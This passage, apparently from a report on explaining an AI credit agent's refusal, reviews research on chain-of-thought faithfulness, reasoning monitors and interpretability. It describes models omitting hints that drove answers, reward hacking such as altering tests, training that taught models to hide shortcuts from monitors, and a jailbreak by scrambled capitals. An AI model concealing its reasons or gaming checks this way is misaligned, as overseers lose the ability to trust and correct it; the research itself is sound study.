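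The difference affects other customers. If the agent treats staff warnings as instructions, any careless remark in a file could lead to a refusal, so the credit manager should block all the notes. If it looks for signs of fraud, it may find them in the order history too, so blocking the notes would solve only part of the problem.

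## Does the agent's written reasoning show why it acted?

The reruns showed that the staff note made a refusal more likely, but not how the agent interpreted the note. The reasoning that the agent wrote at step 5 of the trace, just before it refused, might show this. There, the agent called the credit score weak and did not mention the note.

Researchers call such text a chain of thought. The model writes it piece by piece, and each piece becomes part of the input for everything after it, so the reasoning can influence the decision that follows. But the model also receives the whole prompt, including the note, and its reasoning need not mention every part of the prompt that affects the decision.

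### Reasoning before, accounts after

The retailer could have three explanations from the agent: the reasoning at step 5, the email at step 7, and its answer if the credit manager asks in November why it refused. Only the reasoning existed before the refusal, so the email and the November answer can't have contributed to it.

An answer like the one in November is a self-explanation. The model has no memory of the calculations it performed in July. It reads the log and writes a likely explanation, much as it could for another agent's log. If the supplier has replaced the model since July, a different model writes the explanation.

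An agent's final message can also leave out information that appears in its reasoning. In *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, Young (2026) gave exam questions with misleading hints to 12 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. In 10,506 cases, a model chose the wrong answer that the hint pointed to. Young then searched the reasoning and the visible answer for words that referred to the hint, such as "professor" or "metadata".

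| Where words about the hint appeared | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| Reasoning and answer | 32.4% |
| Reasoning only | 55.4% |
| Answer only | 0.5% |
| Neither | 11.8% |

GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, was an extreme case. Its reasoning contained such words 93% of the time, but none of its 819 answers did. Keyword matching can miss paraphrases and can count a word like "source" when it appears for other reasons. Still, the gap is wide enough that an organisation shouldn't rely on an agent's final message if it can get the reasoning.

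### Three ways reasoning can mislead

*Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) distinguishes three ways written reasoning can fail to reflect what produced an answer, and each needs its own test.

The agent's written reasoning can be a justification after the fact, giving plausible grounds for an answer the prompt has already determined. If the words "be careful" were enough to make the agent refuse, its remarks about the credit score only justified the refusal afterward. To test for this, researchers plant a hint that changes the answer and check whether the reasoning mentions the hint.

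Reasoning can also help a model calculate without describing the calculation. A model runs through its layers again for every piece of text it writes, so writing more gives it more computation before it answers, whatever the words mean. *Let's Think Dot by Dot*, by Pfau and others, describes an extreme case in which the text was just a row of dots. A tester can check for this by deleting or altering parts of the reasoning. If the model needs to write something but gives the same answer whichever sentence the tester removes, the sentences probably don't describe how it reached that answer.

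The wording of an agent's reasoning can also carry information that an ordinary reader would miss. For example, an agent might begin with "Let us review" when it is going to refuse and "Let us look at" when it is going to agree. Roger and Greenblatt have shown that language models can encode reasoning in this way. A tester can check for this by having a second program reword the reasoning without changing its meaning, then letting the agent continue from the new version. If the agent refused 80% of the time with its own wording and 40% with the new one, the exact words apparently affected its decision. Before concluding this, the tester would have to check that the rewording hadn't dropped a fact, because a missing fact could cause the same change.

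### Planted hints

Turpin and others introduced the hint test in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). They added misleading features to prompts, such as an answer suggested by a supposed expert, or worked examples in which the position of the correct answer followed a pattern. The models' answers shifted to match, but their reasoning did not mention these features.

Those models had not had the special training that produces long reasoning, so newer models might do better. Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025) tested two models that had. The researchers asked each question with and without a hint. When the hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. Reasoning that left out the hint also tended to be longer than reasoning that included it, so length is not evidence that a model has disclosed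 what influenced its answer.

Both models are now old. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) extended the experiment to 12 open-weight models from nine families. Each model answered 498 multiple-choice questions once without a hint and once with each of six kinds of hint, for a total of 41,832 runs. When a hint changed the answer, the reasoning acknowledged the hint in between 39.7% of cases (ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash) and 89.9% (DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale). A model's family and training method predicted this rate better than its size did.

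The kind of hint mattered too. Models acknowledged a professor's suggestion in 53.9% of cases, but a hint about their own supposed earlier answer in only 35.5%. Young also describes an experiment by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints in logical puzzles and fewer than 2% of helpful ones. How often a model acknowledges hints in a test can therefore depend heavily on the kind of hint used. None of these hints resembles an employee's remark in a customer's file.

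The retailer can get more relevant evidence from its own reruns, because the note works like a planted hint. By the earlier estimate, about 11 of the 16 refusals depended on the note. If the reasoning mentions the note in 3 of the 16, then in roughly 8 or more refusals it left out the note even though the note changed the outcome.

Written reasoning can leave out something that influenced the agent without being entirely false. According to Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026), Zaman and Srivastava showed in July that a hint can shape the written steps without being mentioned in them. For some models, more than half of the explanations that failed the hint test passed other measures of faithfulness. The agent might have read the warning, looked harder at the score because of it, and then based the refusal on the score. Its reasoning would be true about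 the score but would leave out the warning, and an applicant would still want to know what had made the agent look harder.

### The score depends on the judge

Estimates of how often reasoning is faithful depend on how researchers decide whether it "acknowledges" a hint. In *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, Young (2026) applied three methods to the same 10,276 cases. A program that searched for set phrases classified 74.4% as faithful. The figure rose to 82.6% when a panel of three language models also judged the cases the program had not caught. A single stricter judge, Claude Sonnet 4, classified 69.7% as faithful.

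The models' ranking also changed. Qwen3.5-27B came first under the panel, with 98.9%, and seventh under Claude Sonnet 4, with 68.3%. A company choosing a model for its candour might therefore choose differently depending on which test of the same texts it read.

The procedures disagree partly because some count a mention of the hint as faithful, while the strict judge requires the reasoning to present the hint as a reason for the answer. The difference is clearest for the professor hints, where the panel counted 97.3% of cases as faithful and Claude Sonnet 4 counted only 53.9%. The panel counted 883 cases as faithful that Claude Sonnet 4 rejected, and the reverse happened in only 2.

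Suppose the retailer's agent had written, "There is a staff note about a late fee. The credit score is weak, so I will refuse." A search for mentions of the note would pass this text. But if the reruns showed that the note had caused the refusal, a judge who asked what reason the agent gave would fail it. An organisation that quotes a faithfulness rate for its agent should therefore say what the judge was asked to look for. In *Lie to Me*, the same models' rates ranged from 39.7% to 89.9% under the strict judge and from 37.1% to 98.9% under the panel.

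### Deleting the steps

Hint tests look for what the reasoning leaves out. Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity*, examined whether models use what they put in. They tested 16 models on up to six kinds of task, including film reviews, school mathematics and medical questions. They deleted one sentence of the reasoning at a time and recorded how often the answer changed, which they call necessity. They also gave the model each sentence alone and recorded how often that was enough to produce the answer, which they call sufficiency. The two figures combine into one score:

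score = necessity × (1 − sufficiency)

The score for OpenAI's o4-mini on film reviews is 0.883 × (1 − 0.016) = 0.869. GPT-5.4 had a necessity of 0.1% and a sufficiency of 98.2% on the same task, so its score is practically zero.

On medical questions, Claude Opus 4.6 could write a diagnosis in eleven steps, but removing any one step changed its answer less than 2% of the time. A doctor who checked the steps might be checking sentences that did not affect the answer.

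Basu and Chakraborty also compared each model's accuracy with and without written steps, which led them to three types of reasoning. These are some of their examples:

| Model and task | Change in accuracy from writing steps | Answers changed by deleting a step | Their label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-Ultra, mathematics | +43 points | 89% | Genuine |
| Kimi-K2.5, mathematics | +94 points | 1% | Scaffolding |
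| GPT-OSS-120B, medical questions | +76 points | 1% | Scaffolding |
| Claude Opus 4.6, film reviews | −5 points | 15% | Decoration |

"Scaffolding" is text that helps a model calculate without describing how it does so. Kimi-K2.5 solved 2% of the mathematics problems without written steps and 96% with them, yet almost no single step mattered.

These labels may be too harsh. If a later sentence repeats the result of an earlier one, deleting the earlier sentence changes nothing even if the model used it. Reruns can miss a cause for the same reason, when either of two causes is enough to produce the result. High necessity isn't always a good sign either. MiniMax-M2.5 wrote nine steps about a review that called a film "very, very slow". Deleting the step that noted the absence of positive words flipped the answer to "positive", even though the first step still described "slow" as negative, so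 the model's judgment seems fragile.

A better instruction might not help the retailer much. When Basu and Chakraborty asked DeepSeek-V3.2 to explain why each step was necessary and what would change without it, the model wrote more steps (17.6 on average, up from 12.3), but necessity rose only from 14.1% to 15.4%.

Whether the cues conflicted made a larger difference. Deleting a step changed Claude Opus's answer 3% of the time when a review contained a single cue, and 35% of the time when it contained conflicting cues, such as terrible acting and a beautiful story. Two other models showed smaller increases. A request with an acceptable score and a worrying note also has conflicting cues, so the written steps may matter more there than these averages suggest.

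Deleting sentences can't show whether a decision depends on more than its stated grounds. Liu, Zhang and Lei (2026), in *Reasoning in Two Dimensions*, measure this with the model's probabilities. In a simplified example, suppose the probability of a refusal is 20% when the model has only the prompt, 40% when it also has the sentence that supposedly justifies the refusal, and 80% when it has all of its earlier reasoning:

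- Dependence on the stated ground: log₂(40/20) = 1 bit
- Dependence on other parts of the reasoning: log₂(80/40) = 1 bit

Half of the dependence falls outside the stated reason, so the unfaithful share is 50%. In tests on mathematics and on questions that require several facts, this share tended to be higher when there was more uncertainty about the answer, but it was only weakly or inconsistently related to whether the answer was correct. A sensible decision therefore does not prove that the reasoning was faithful. The measure also takes the prompt as given, so it would not detect a staff note that affected the refusal directly.

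### Why the reasoning is still worth reading

Mayne and others take a more favourable view in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*. After evaluating 18 leading models, they argue that a model's explanations of itself help people predict its behaviour. On this view, an explanation has to let a reader work out what the model would do in other cases, even if it doesn't copy the model's calculation.

The retailer's credit manager could try this. If the agent attributes its refusals to low scores, the manager can use scores to predict its decisions on 50 other requests, then check the predictions. Good predictions would show that the stated reason is useful for managing the agent. But if only two of those 50 customers have a warning in their file, the manager could be right 48 times and never notice that warnings lead to refusals. An explanation can therefore predict most decisions well and still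 be wrong about the disputed one.

METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, has argued that written reasoning can be informative even when it is unfaithful. Reasoning that leaves things out can still provide evidence, and its usefulness depends on how often it reveals an influence when there is one.

For a rough calculation, suppose that before reading the agent's reasoning, the retailer thinks there is a 50% chance that the note mattered. Suppose also that if the note didn't matter, the agent would leave it out of its reasoning 90% of the time, and that if it did matter, the agent would acknowledge it as often as one of the tested models acknowledged hints. The retailer then reads the reasoning and finds that the note isn't in it.

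| Model with the same rate of acknowledgment | Rate | Chance that the note mattered all the same |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 25% | 45% |
| Seed-1.6-Flash | 39.7% | 40% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | 89.9% | 10% |

For the first two models, the fact that the reasoning doesn't mention the note hardly changes the estimate. For the third, it is good evidence that the note played no part, but not enough to tell an applicant so. The retailer also can't assume that its agent treats staff notes the way these models treat hints in exam questions.

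An agent's written reasoning can be most useful for what it does mention. In OpenAI's *CoT Monitoring* (2025), a weaker model read a coding agent's reasoning to check whether the agent was cheating on its task. This could be far more effective than checking only the agent's actions and outputs.

However, Exame reports a recent test in which seeing an agent's reasoning made violations harder to find. The UK's AI Security Institute had GPT-6.2 Astra look for violations in records of GPT-6 Astra's actions during a simulation. GPT-6.2 Astra missed 19% of the records with a violation when it had only the actions, and 51% when it also had the full reasoning. OpenAI published the result without giving the number of records or an explanation. The reasoning may have made the violations look acceptable. A reviewer at the retailer would do well to examine the agent's actions and write down what seems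 wrong before reading the reasoning.

### What training does to the text

Developers train reasoning models largely by reinforcement learning. The model attempts many tasks, a program scores the attempts, and the developer adjusts the model so that high-scoring attempts become more likely. Sometimes a model finds a shortcut that scores well without doing the task, which researchers call reward hacking. For example, a model may change a software test so that a faulty program passes.

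If the scoring program reads the reasoning and deducts points for shortcuts, the model can avoid the penalty by giving up the shortcuts or by no longer mentioning them. Google found that such a penalty had accidentally reached the written reasoning in a small training run that was not part of any production model. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). During training, signs of shortcuts became 26% more common in the solutions, while words about shortcuts became 61% less common in the reasoning. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

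If the number of shortcuts also grew by 26%, then by the end the model was taking about four times as many shortcuts it didn't mention as at the start. In a comparable run where the scoring program no longer received the reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant. The penalty is therefore the likely cause, though this comparison rests on a single small run.

Google avoids training its models against the programs that monitor their reasoning, according to a passage quoted in thezvi's *Gemini 4 Argon*. In 2025, OpenAI deliberately tried penalizing models for reasoning that such a monitor flagged. Its researchers found that light use of the penalty produced more capable and better-behaved agents, but Davies and Bearman cite the same research as a warning that stronger pressure can teach a model to hide what it is doing.

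A retailer could make this mistake on a small scale if its credit manager has the agent's model trained further on past runs and marks down every run whose reasoning mentions a staff note. The agent may learn to leave the notes out of its reasoning while still using them. The manager should score the decisions instead.

Written reasoning can be unfaithful even when training doesn't score it. Anthropic's 2025 study rewarded models for choosing wrong answers that a hint pointed to. The models learned to follow the hints but mentioned them less than 2% of the time, and often wrote false justifications. Evidence on reinforcement learning in general is mixed. Basu and Chakraborty credit it for the high scores of o4-mini and DeepSeek-R1, but they also cite work by Han and others in which a common form of reinforcement learning lowered faithfulness by 10 to 14 points.

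Training can also make reasoning more open. Turpin, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Models to Verbalize Reward Hacking in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, first taught a model to acknowledge hints in its reasoning and then rewarded it for following other hints to wrong answers. After this second stage, the model still followed the hints, but only 6% of its responses did so without acknowledging them, compared with 88% for a model that had skipped the first stage.

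### What developers report about their newest models

Monitorability is how well a reader can tell from a model's written reasoning what the model is doing. Developers report on it in system cards, the documents they publish with a new model. Davies and Bearman compared the cards published up to mid-October 2026 and found signs that monitorability is declining.

| Model | Reading the reasoning | Changing the reasoning on instruction |
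|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | "A substantial decrease" in monitorability; less faithful in some scenarios than an earlier model | Substantially more able than GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5 Thinking |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | Concerns similar to OpenAI's | Slightly more able than Claude Mythos Preview, with the most effective prompt |
| Gemini 4 Argon | "More challenging" than past models, but still "legible, informative" | No more able than Gemini 3.1 Pro, after allowing for length |

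OpenAI also reported that GPT-6 Astra can complete many more kinds of task without writing any reasoning. Such a model may not need written reasoning for a decision as simple as an instalment request, and if it doesn't, any reasoning it writes is less likely to show what the decision depended on.

The last column concerns controllability, which is a model's ability to follow instructions about its reasoning, such as to answer a genetics question without using the word "chromosome" in that reasoning. The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning* reports that GPT-5.4 Thinking followed such instructions only 0.3% of the time when its reasoning was 10,000 characters long. An earlier model, told to avoid the word "XOR", wrote in its reasoning that it had already used the word, then used it four more times. These failures were reassuring, because a model that can't reshape its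 reasoning can't easily disguise it. The increase in controllability in GPT-6 Astra removes some of that reassurance, though Davies and Bearman note that a model with this ability doesn't necessarily use it.

Google's comparison of Gemini 4 Argon with Gemini 3.1 Pro is less reassuring than it sounds. Cheng points out that Gemini 3.1 Pro controls its reasoning better than any other current model, so Gemini 4 Argon could score well below it and still control its reasoning better than rival models do.

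Anthropic's automated audits of its models still find unfaithful reasoning, but less in the more powerful ones. Readers can't tell from the cards which company's model is the most faithful, because each company uses its own tests. None of the three publishes results for all three ways reasoning can mislead. A retailer choosing a model for credit decisions would have to test the models itself on cases like its own.

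### What can an organisation quote?

Written reasoning is a reliable record only of what the model wrote before it acted, and the retailer can quote it as such. Whether the retailer can also say the reasoning shows why the model acted depends on what else the retailer knows.

| Statement to the applicant | Can the retailer make it? |
|---|---|
| "Before refusing, the agent wrote that your credit score was weak." | Yes, if the trace contains those words |
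| "The agent refused because your credit score was weak." | Not on the strength of the reasoning alone |
| "The agent did not mention the staff note, so the note played no part." | No; the reruns contradict it, and silence would be weak evidence even without them |
| "The agent has since told us that it refused because of your score." | No; that answer is a new text, not a record of the decision |
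| "The agent called your score weak, but it was above our minimum." | Yes; anyone can check this against the credit policy |

The last statement, which is already in the retailer's letter, gives the applicant something to contest even if the score did not affect the refusal.

If the reasoning had mentioned the note, the retailer should have disclosed that at once. Quoting a harmless passage while leaving out an awkward one would make the explanation misleading, even if every quoted word were accurate. The retailer should then have tested whether the note affected the decision, because a model's reasoning can mention a fact that doesn't change its decision.

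The retailer also needs to know whether it has the model's raw reasoning or a summary. If the supplier provides only a summary, as OpenAI does for Codex, the retailer should label it as one, because the reader is not seeing the model's own text. Raw reasoning can be hard to read, and in a report on misbehaving agents, OpenAI printed plain-language "translations" beside the original passages. A company that does the same should keep the original so that an auditor can check the translation.

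Reasoning that nobody has tested is a poor basis for the explanation that the CJEU or US credit law requires, but the retailer can combine it with the reruns:

> Before refusing your request, the agent wrote that your credit score was weak, but it did not mention the staff note. Our tests show that the note made a refusal much more likely. We do not know how the agent interpreted the note.

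## Why can the model's internal reasoning not yet be traced?

The retailer has told the applicant that it does not know how the agent interpreted the staff note. To find out, someone would have to trace the model's calculation from the words "be careful" to the refusal. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, which explains neural networks by their inner workings, can now trace parts of such calculations, but not yet a whole one for a decision like this.

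### What a full trace would contain

A full trace would be a causal account that runs from the text of the prompt, through the model's internal activity, to the action. People would have to be able to understand every stage, and someone would have to check the links by intervention, changing one stage inside the model and seeing whether the later stages change as the account predicts.

In the €600 case, a trace might show that the words "be careful" activated the model's internal representation of fraud, and that this led to the refusal. To check this, researchers would leave the note in the prompt and suppress only that representation. If the model then agreed to the instalments, and suppressing its representation of staff instructions made no difference, the retailer would know that the model had refused because it read the note as a sign of fraud rather than as an instruction from staff.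 Rerunning the model with different inputs can't separate the two readings as directly.

Whoever runs the model can record every number it computes, but working out what the numbers mean is hard. A complete recording would contain billions of multiplications for each word, and the applicant could learn nothing from it.

### Activations, features and circuits

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each token as a long list of numbers. It then updates these numbers, called activations, layer by layer. The activations are different for every text, while the model's parameters stay the same.

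Each layer has two main parts. The first, attention, moves information between tokens, so the word "careful" can affect what the model writes much later. The second is a large set of artificial neurons, which process the information at each token separately. Each neuron takes in many numbers, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the results and puts out one number. When that number is large, researchers say the neuron fires.

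A feature is a pattern of activations that stands for something recognisable, such as Texas or a harmful request. A circuit is a group of connected features that together produce a behaviour.

Tracing would be easier if every concept had its own neuron, with one for Texas and another for fraud. For years, the usual view was that models represent more concepts than they have neurons, so they spread each concept over several neurons. Researchers call this superposition. Astral Codex Ten's *The Story So Far* gives a simple example with three neurons. Neurons 1 and 2 firing together might mean "cat", 1 and 3 "chair", and 2 and 3 "bread". A hundred neurons would give 4,950 such pairs. But someone who looked only at neuron 1 would see it fire for both cats and chairs, and couldn't tell which one the model was representing.

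### How to build an attribution graph

The best-known attempt to trace a model's calculation despite superposition is the attribution graph. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) describe how to build one in *Circuit Tracing*. Their team at Anthropic applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from 2024.

The first step is to train a more readable substitute for the model's neurons. The substitute has to reproduce the neurons' output, but its training penalises it for using many of its parts, called features, at once. The substitute for Haiku had 30 million features, and on average only 235 were active at each token. With so few active at a time, each feature is more likely to match a single concept.

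The substitute's output for Haiku had an average error of 21.7%, and the substitute for a smaller research model had an error of 11.5%. When the researchers ran the smaller model's substitute in place of the real neurons, it chose the same next token as the original model on 50% of the test prompts. That test was fairly hard because it left out tokens that the original model predicted with high confidence.

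To study a particular prompt, the researchers correct the substitute model so that it gives exactly the same output as the original on that prompt. They copy the attention patterns from the original model, and wherever the substitute's values differ from the original's, they add the difference as an "error node", which has no interpretation.

They can now draw a graph with arrows from each active feature to the later features it affects:

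influence of A on B = activity of A × strength of the connection from A to B

The arrows that arrive at a feature add up to its total input, and the feature becomes active if the total passes a threshold. With invented numbers, the input to a feature that promotes refusal might look like this:

| Source | Activity | Connection | Influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning about a customer | 4 | 0.6 | +2.4 |
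| Weak credit score | 3 | 0.3 | +0.9 |
| Regular customer | 2 | −0.4 | −0.8 |
| Error node | No interpretation | No interpretation | +0.5 |
| Total | | | 3.0 |

Here the warning matters most, and 0.5 of the total comes from a source that nobody can read.

Even a short prompt can produce a graph with millions of arrows, so a program removes those that contribute least to the output. The smaller graph typically has a tenth of the nodes and still explains about 80% of the behaviour that the full graph explained. People then label each remaining feature by looking at examples of text that activate it, and group features that play the same role.

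The introductory example in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) is the sentence "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which Haiku completes with "Austin". In the graph, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for "capital" to promote the answer. The model therefore worked out the state as a step towards naming the city, although it also used a shortcut that skipped this step.

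The graph describes the substitute model, so the researchers test it on the original to check that it is a trace of the model's reasoning and not just a plausible story. When they suppressed the Texas features and activated features for California instead, Haiku answered "Sacramento".

The example closest to a decision about a person concerns a pregnant patient with high blood pressure and pain under the ribs. The researchers asked Haiku which other symptom a doctor should ask about, and it answered "visual disturbances". In the graph, the pregnancy and the blood pressure activated features for preeclampsia, a dangerous condition that the prompt never named, and these features promoted the answer. When the researchers suppressed them, the model suggested asking about a loss of appetite, which fits its second candidate, a disease of the bile system. But in another medical case, where the model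 asked a tired and breathless man about chest pain, the researchers couldn't tell from the graph whether it was weighing one diagnosis against another.

### How the model added 36 and 59

Haiku correctly answers 95 when asked for 36 + 59. Lindsey and colleagues found that it uses two main paths at once. One estimates the size of the sum, combining "something near 36" and "something near 60" into "about 92". The other handles only the last digits, where a feature for "ends in 6 plus ends in 9" leads to "the sum ends in 5". Near the end, the model combines the two results to get 95, the number near 92 that ends in 5.

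When the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, it said it had used the method taught in schools, adding 6 and 9, carrying the 1 and then adding the tens, but the graph showed no such procedure.

Interventions supported the graph. When Ameisen and colleagues suppressed the features for the final 6, the model answered 98. The tens digit stayed the same because it depended on the other path, while the last digit became 8, as it would for 9 + 9. They warn against reading too much into this number, since suppressing the final 9 gave 91, not the 92 expected by the same reasoning.

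The same feature for 6 plus 9 was also active in text that doesn't look like arithmetic. One example was a list of scientific references, where the model was about to write the year of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. That year is 1995, which is 36 plus 1959, the year before the journal was founded. When the researchers replaced the feature with the one for 9 plus 9, the model predicted 1998.

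Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model learned to add and to explain addition in separate ways. Training rewarded correct sums and reinforced whatever calculation produced them, while the model learned to explain by imitating explanations that people had written. If that is right, a lending agent could learn to explain decisions as a credit officer would without making them the same way. The example shows that a model's explanation can differ from its actual calculation, but one sum in a small model can't show how common this is.

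### What the graphs leave out

The researchers say the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Even for those prompts, they found only a small fraction of the mechanisms involved, and they published only successful examples. The one-quarter figure is a subjective estimate made in early 2025 for one model, so it shows only roughly how well the method works and is a poor guide to today's tools.

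Some of the calculation is missing because it falls into the error nodes. Ameisen and colleagues describe a user who asked for a program that searches a computer for passwords, typing the request in scrambled capitals to get past the model's safeguards. The model refused. The researchers could see features that promote refusal, but almost everything active on the request itself was an error node, so they couldn't trace where the refusal came from, a problem similar to the retailer's.

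The original method also didn't explain attention. It recorded that information moved from one token to another, but not why. For a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, the graph showed that the model answered "B" because something had marked B as correct, but not how the model had identified 1945 as the right year. Four months later, *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) extended the graphs to also explain attention patterns in terms of features. This was probably the most important addition to the original method.

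The graphs also show only active features, although inactive ones can matter. Haiku has features that make it respond that it can't answer, and features for well-known people suppress them. To explain why the model answers a question about a person it has no information about, a researcher has to find out what kept those features inactive, and there are millions of inactive features to search. Tracing why the retailer's agent never checked the applicant's income would likewise require explaining why something didn't happen.

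More than one graph can fit the same behaviour. Ameisen and colleagues compared two kinds of substitute model on the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:". One produced a graph with a seven-step chain, in which features for Copenhagen activated one another from layer to layer. The other combined them into features in the first layer, so its graph had no chain. They preferred the shorter graph because it is easier to read, but acknowledge that it would be wrong if the original model does use the chain.

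Interventions can rule out some wrong graphs. In the smaller model, the graph's estimate of how much one feature influences another agreed fairly well with the effect researchers saw when they switched the first feature off (rank correlation 0.72). However, the substitute model matches the original less closely as the effects of a change pass through more layers. The researchers also usually altered whole groups of features and chose the layers where this had the largest effect, so their tests are coarser than the graphs they support.

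The labels researchers give to features are also guesses. Ameisen and colleagues made many labeling mistakes even in arithmetic, where they could check a feature against all 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100. They had thought the feature for "6 plus 9" meant "the sum ends in 5" when they looked only at examples of text. They ask how much worse this must be with dozens of slightly different features for refusal. An applicant who read that "a fraud feature" had caused their rejection would be relying on a name someone gave a pattern after looking at a few dozen snippets of text.

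### Do neurons mean one thing after all?

Many of these problems come from the substitute, which researchers built because they thought the model's own neurons were unreadable. That belief became the subject of a public dispute in October 2026. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argued that researchers had misread their own evidence, including evidence he had helped publish.

The most famous example of a neuron that seemed to respond to an arbitrary mixture of things came from an image model and fired for both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Cammarata now thinks it detects V-shapes, which both have. Other neurons come to detect related things during training. One that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain those letters. In Qwen3-32B, an open language model, he estimates that about 90% of neuron "poles" (the positive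 or negative side of a neuron's output) have one main function, 7% have two related ones, and 2% to 4% are not yet understood.

In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) removed the weakest 92.2% of a language model's neuron activations at each step, and its prediction error rose by only 2.9%. They also had AI agents write a description of each neuron they studied. Using a description, another model could distinguish text that made the neuron fire from random text with 95% accuracy. A harder test replaced the neuron's real activity with token-by-token predictions. Where the neuron fired strongly, this repaired 73% of the repairable damage from switching it off. They acknowledge that some neurons respond to unrelated things.

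Shone and Dunlap (2026) report similar findings from Anthropic in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*. They looked at what neurons add to the model's calculation, as well as at what makes them fire. One neuron fires for both the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel. It adds "John" in both cases, which connects two otherwise unrelated subjects. In their samples, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% of cases or fewer. Facts were usually spread over many neurons, but most of those neurons represented something related to the fact.

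Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) had already traced circuits this way in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*. They found that explanations using raw neurons can be as compact as those using learned features, and that about a hundred neurons were enough for one of their tasks.

According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'*, Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, finds the work interesting but thinks it defines a single meaning too loosely, and says several of the examples still look mixed. Cammarata reports that the share depends on how one treats weak activations and on what counts as "one thing", and advises against taking a single score too seriously.

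Progress since 2023 has also been smaller than it looks. That year, a project that Cammarata had started at OpenAI judged 1.7% of the neurons in GPT-2 XL interpretable, but thezvi points out in *I Can See Everything* that this figure is not directly comparable with the more recent 90%. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* gives a closer comparison, reporting that Cammarata now finds one main meaning in about 70% of a random sample of 500 neurons from the same model. The margin of sampling error is about four percentage points, but it is unclear whether another researcher would have counted the same neurons.

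In *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) thinks that models pack concepts together in the lists of numbers that pass between layers, but not in the neurons. If so, each camp has been right about a different part of the model.

The evidence suggests neurons are a much better starting point than most researchers believed two years ago, and a method that uses them directly avoids the errors introduced by a substitute for them. But this doesn't mean anyone can read a model's decision from its neurons. A reader who knows that a neuron adds "John" still doesn't know which John the model is about to discuss. Hindustan Times reports that Nanda worries a neuron with a harmless meaning could contribute to something harmful in combination with others, so understanding neurons one at a time can't guarantee a complete picture.

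The combinations are harder to follow in larger models. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) repeated the removal test on 23 open models. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons for each token, 21.5% in the largest Gemma 3 model against 37.9% in the smallest. But the largest model has so many more neurons that it still needed about twenty times as many as the smallest.

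### Turning activations into sentences

Another approach uses a language model to describe the activations in words instead of building a graph. In May 2026, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues trained two models together to do this (*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*). One receives an activation from the model under study and writes a description of it. The other receives only the description and tries to reconstruct the activation. The pair is scored on how closely the reconstruction matches the original, so the description has to contain real information about the activation.

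This method has revealed information that the model's own text didn't contain. *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say* (Dubach, 2026) reports that the descriptions indicated Claude was treating its task as a test in 26% of runs on a standard set of programming problems, compared with less than 1% of ordinary conversations with users. AI agents also used the method to investigate a model that researchers had given a hidden flaw. They succeeded in only 12% to 15% of attempts, though this was four to five times as often as with other methods.

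A description can be partly false and still allow a good reconstruction of the activation. For example, "a polite letter refusing a suspicious customer" might allow a close reconstruction because of "letter" and "refusing", even if nothing in the activation meant "suspicious". The style of the descriptions can also mislead. Dubach notes that the first training examples came from asking a Claude model to imagine what a model's thoughts would sound like, and that later training kept the descriptions close to that style. This is partly why a description can read like an inner monologue.

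A related tool, the activation oracle, is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations, so the retailer's supplier could ask it, "Does the model suspect fraud?" The original paper, *Activation Oracles* (2025), includes a small informal test in which a model wrote fourteen details about the film *Her*, three of them false. The oracle flagged two of the false details and one true detail as doubtful. Asking the model follow-up questions about its claims worked about as well. One example can't give an error rate, and the researchers didn't pursue this use further.

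Later studies found more specific problems. An oracle answers in plain sentences that don't show how certain it is, and often does so when its confidence is low, according to *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026). It can also miss some concepts. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) distinguishes between a concept being present in the activations and an oracle being able to report it. If the oracle answered that the model did not suspect fraud, the retailer couldn't tell whether the suspicion was absent or the oracle had missed it.

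*Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) describes how an oracle may use the activation to reconstruct the surrounding text and then answer from that text. This difficulty matters even more for explaining decisions. In the €600 case, the oracle could infer that the prompt contained "argued about a late fee, be careful" and answer that the model saw the customer as difficult, because any reader would guess that. The answer would sound like a report from inside the model, but the retailer could have guessed all of it from the file.

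All these tools capture only part of the model's activity. Viswanath, an interpretability researcher, cites Anthropic's estimate that another of its tools, the J-lens, accounts for less than a tenth of the activity inside Claude. In Viswanath's experiments on an open model, activity the J-lens does not capture affected the model's behaviour even when the model denied that anything was there.

### From one token to a whole run

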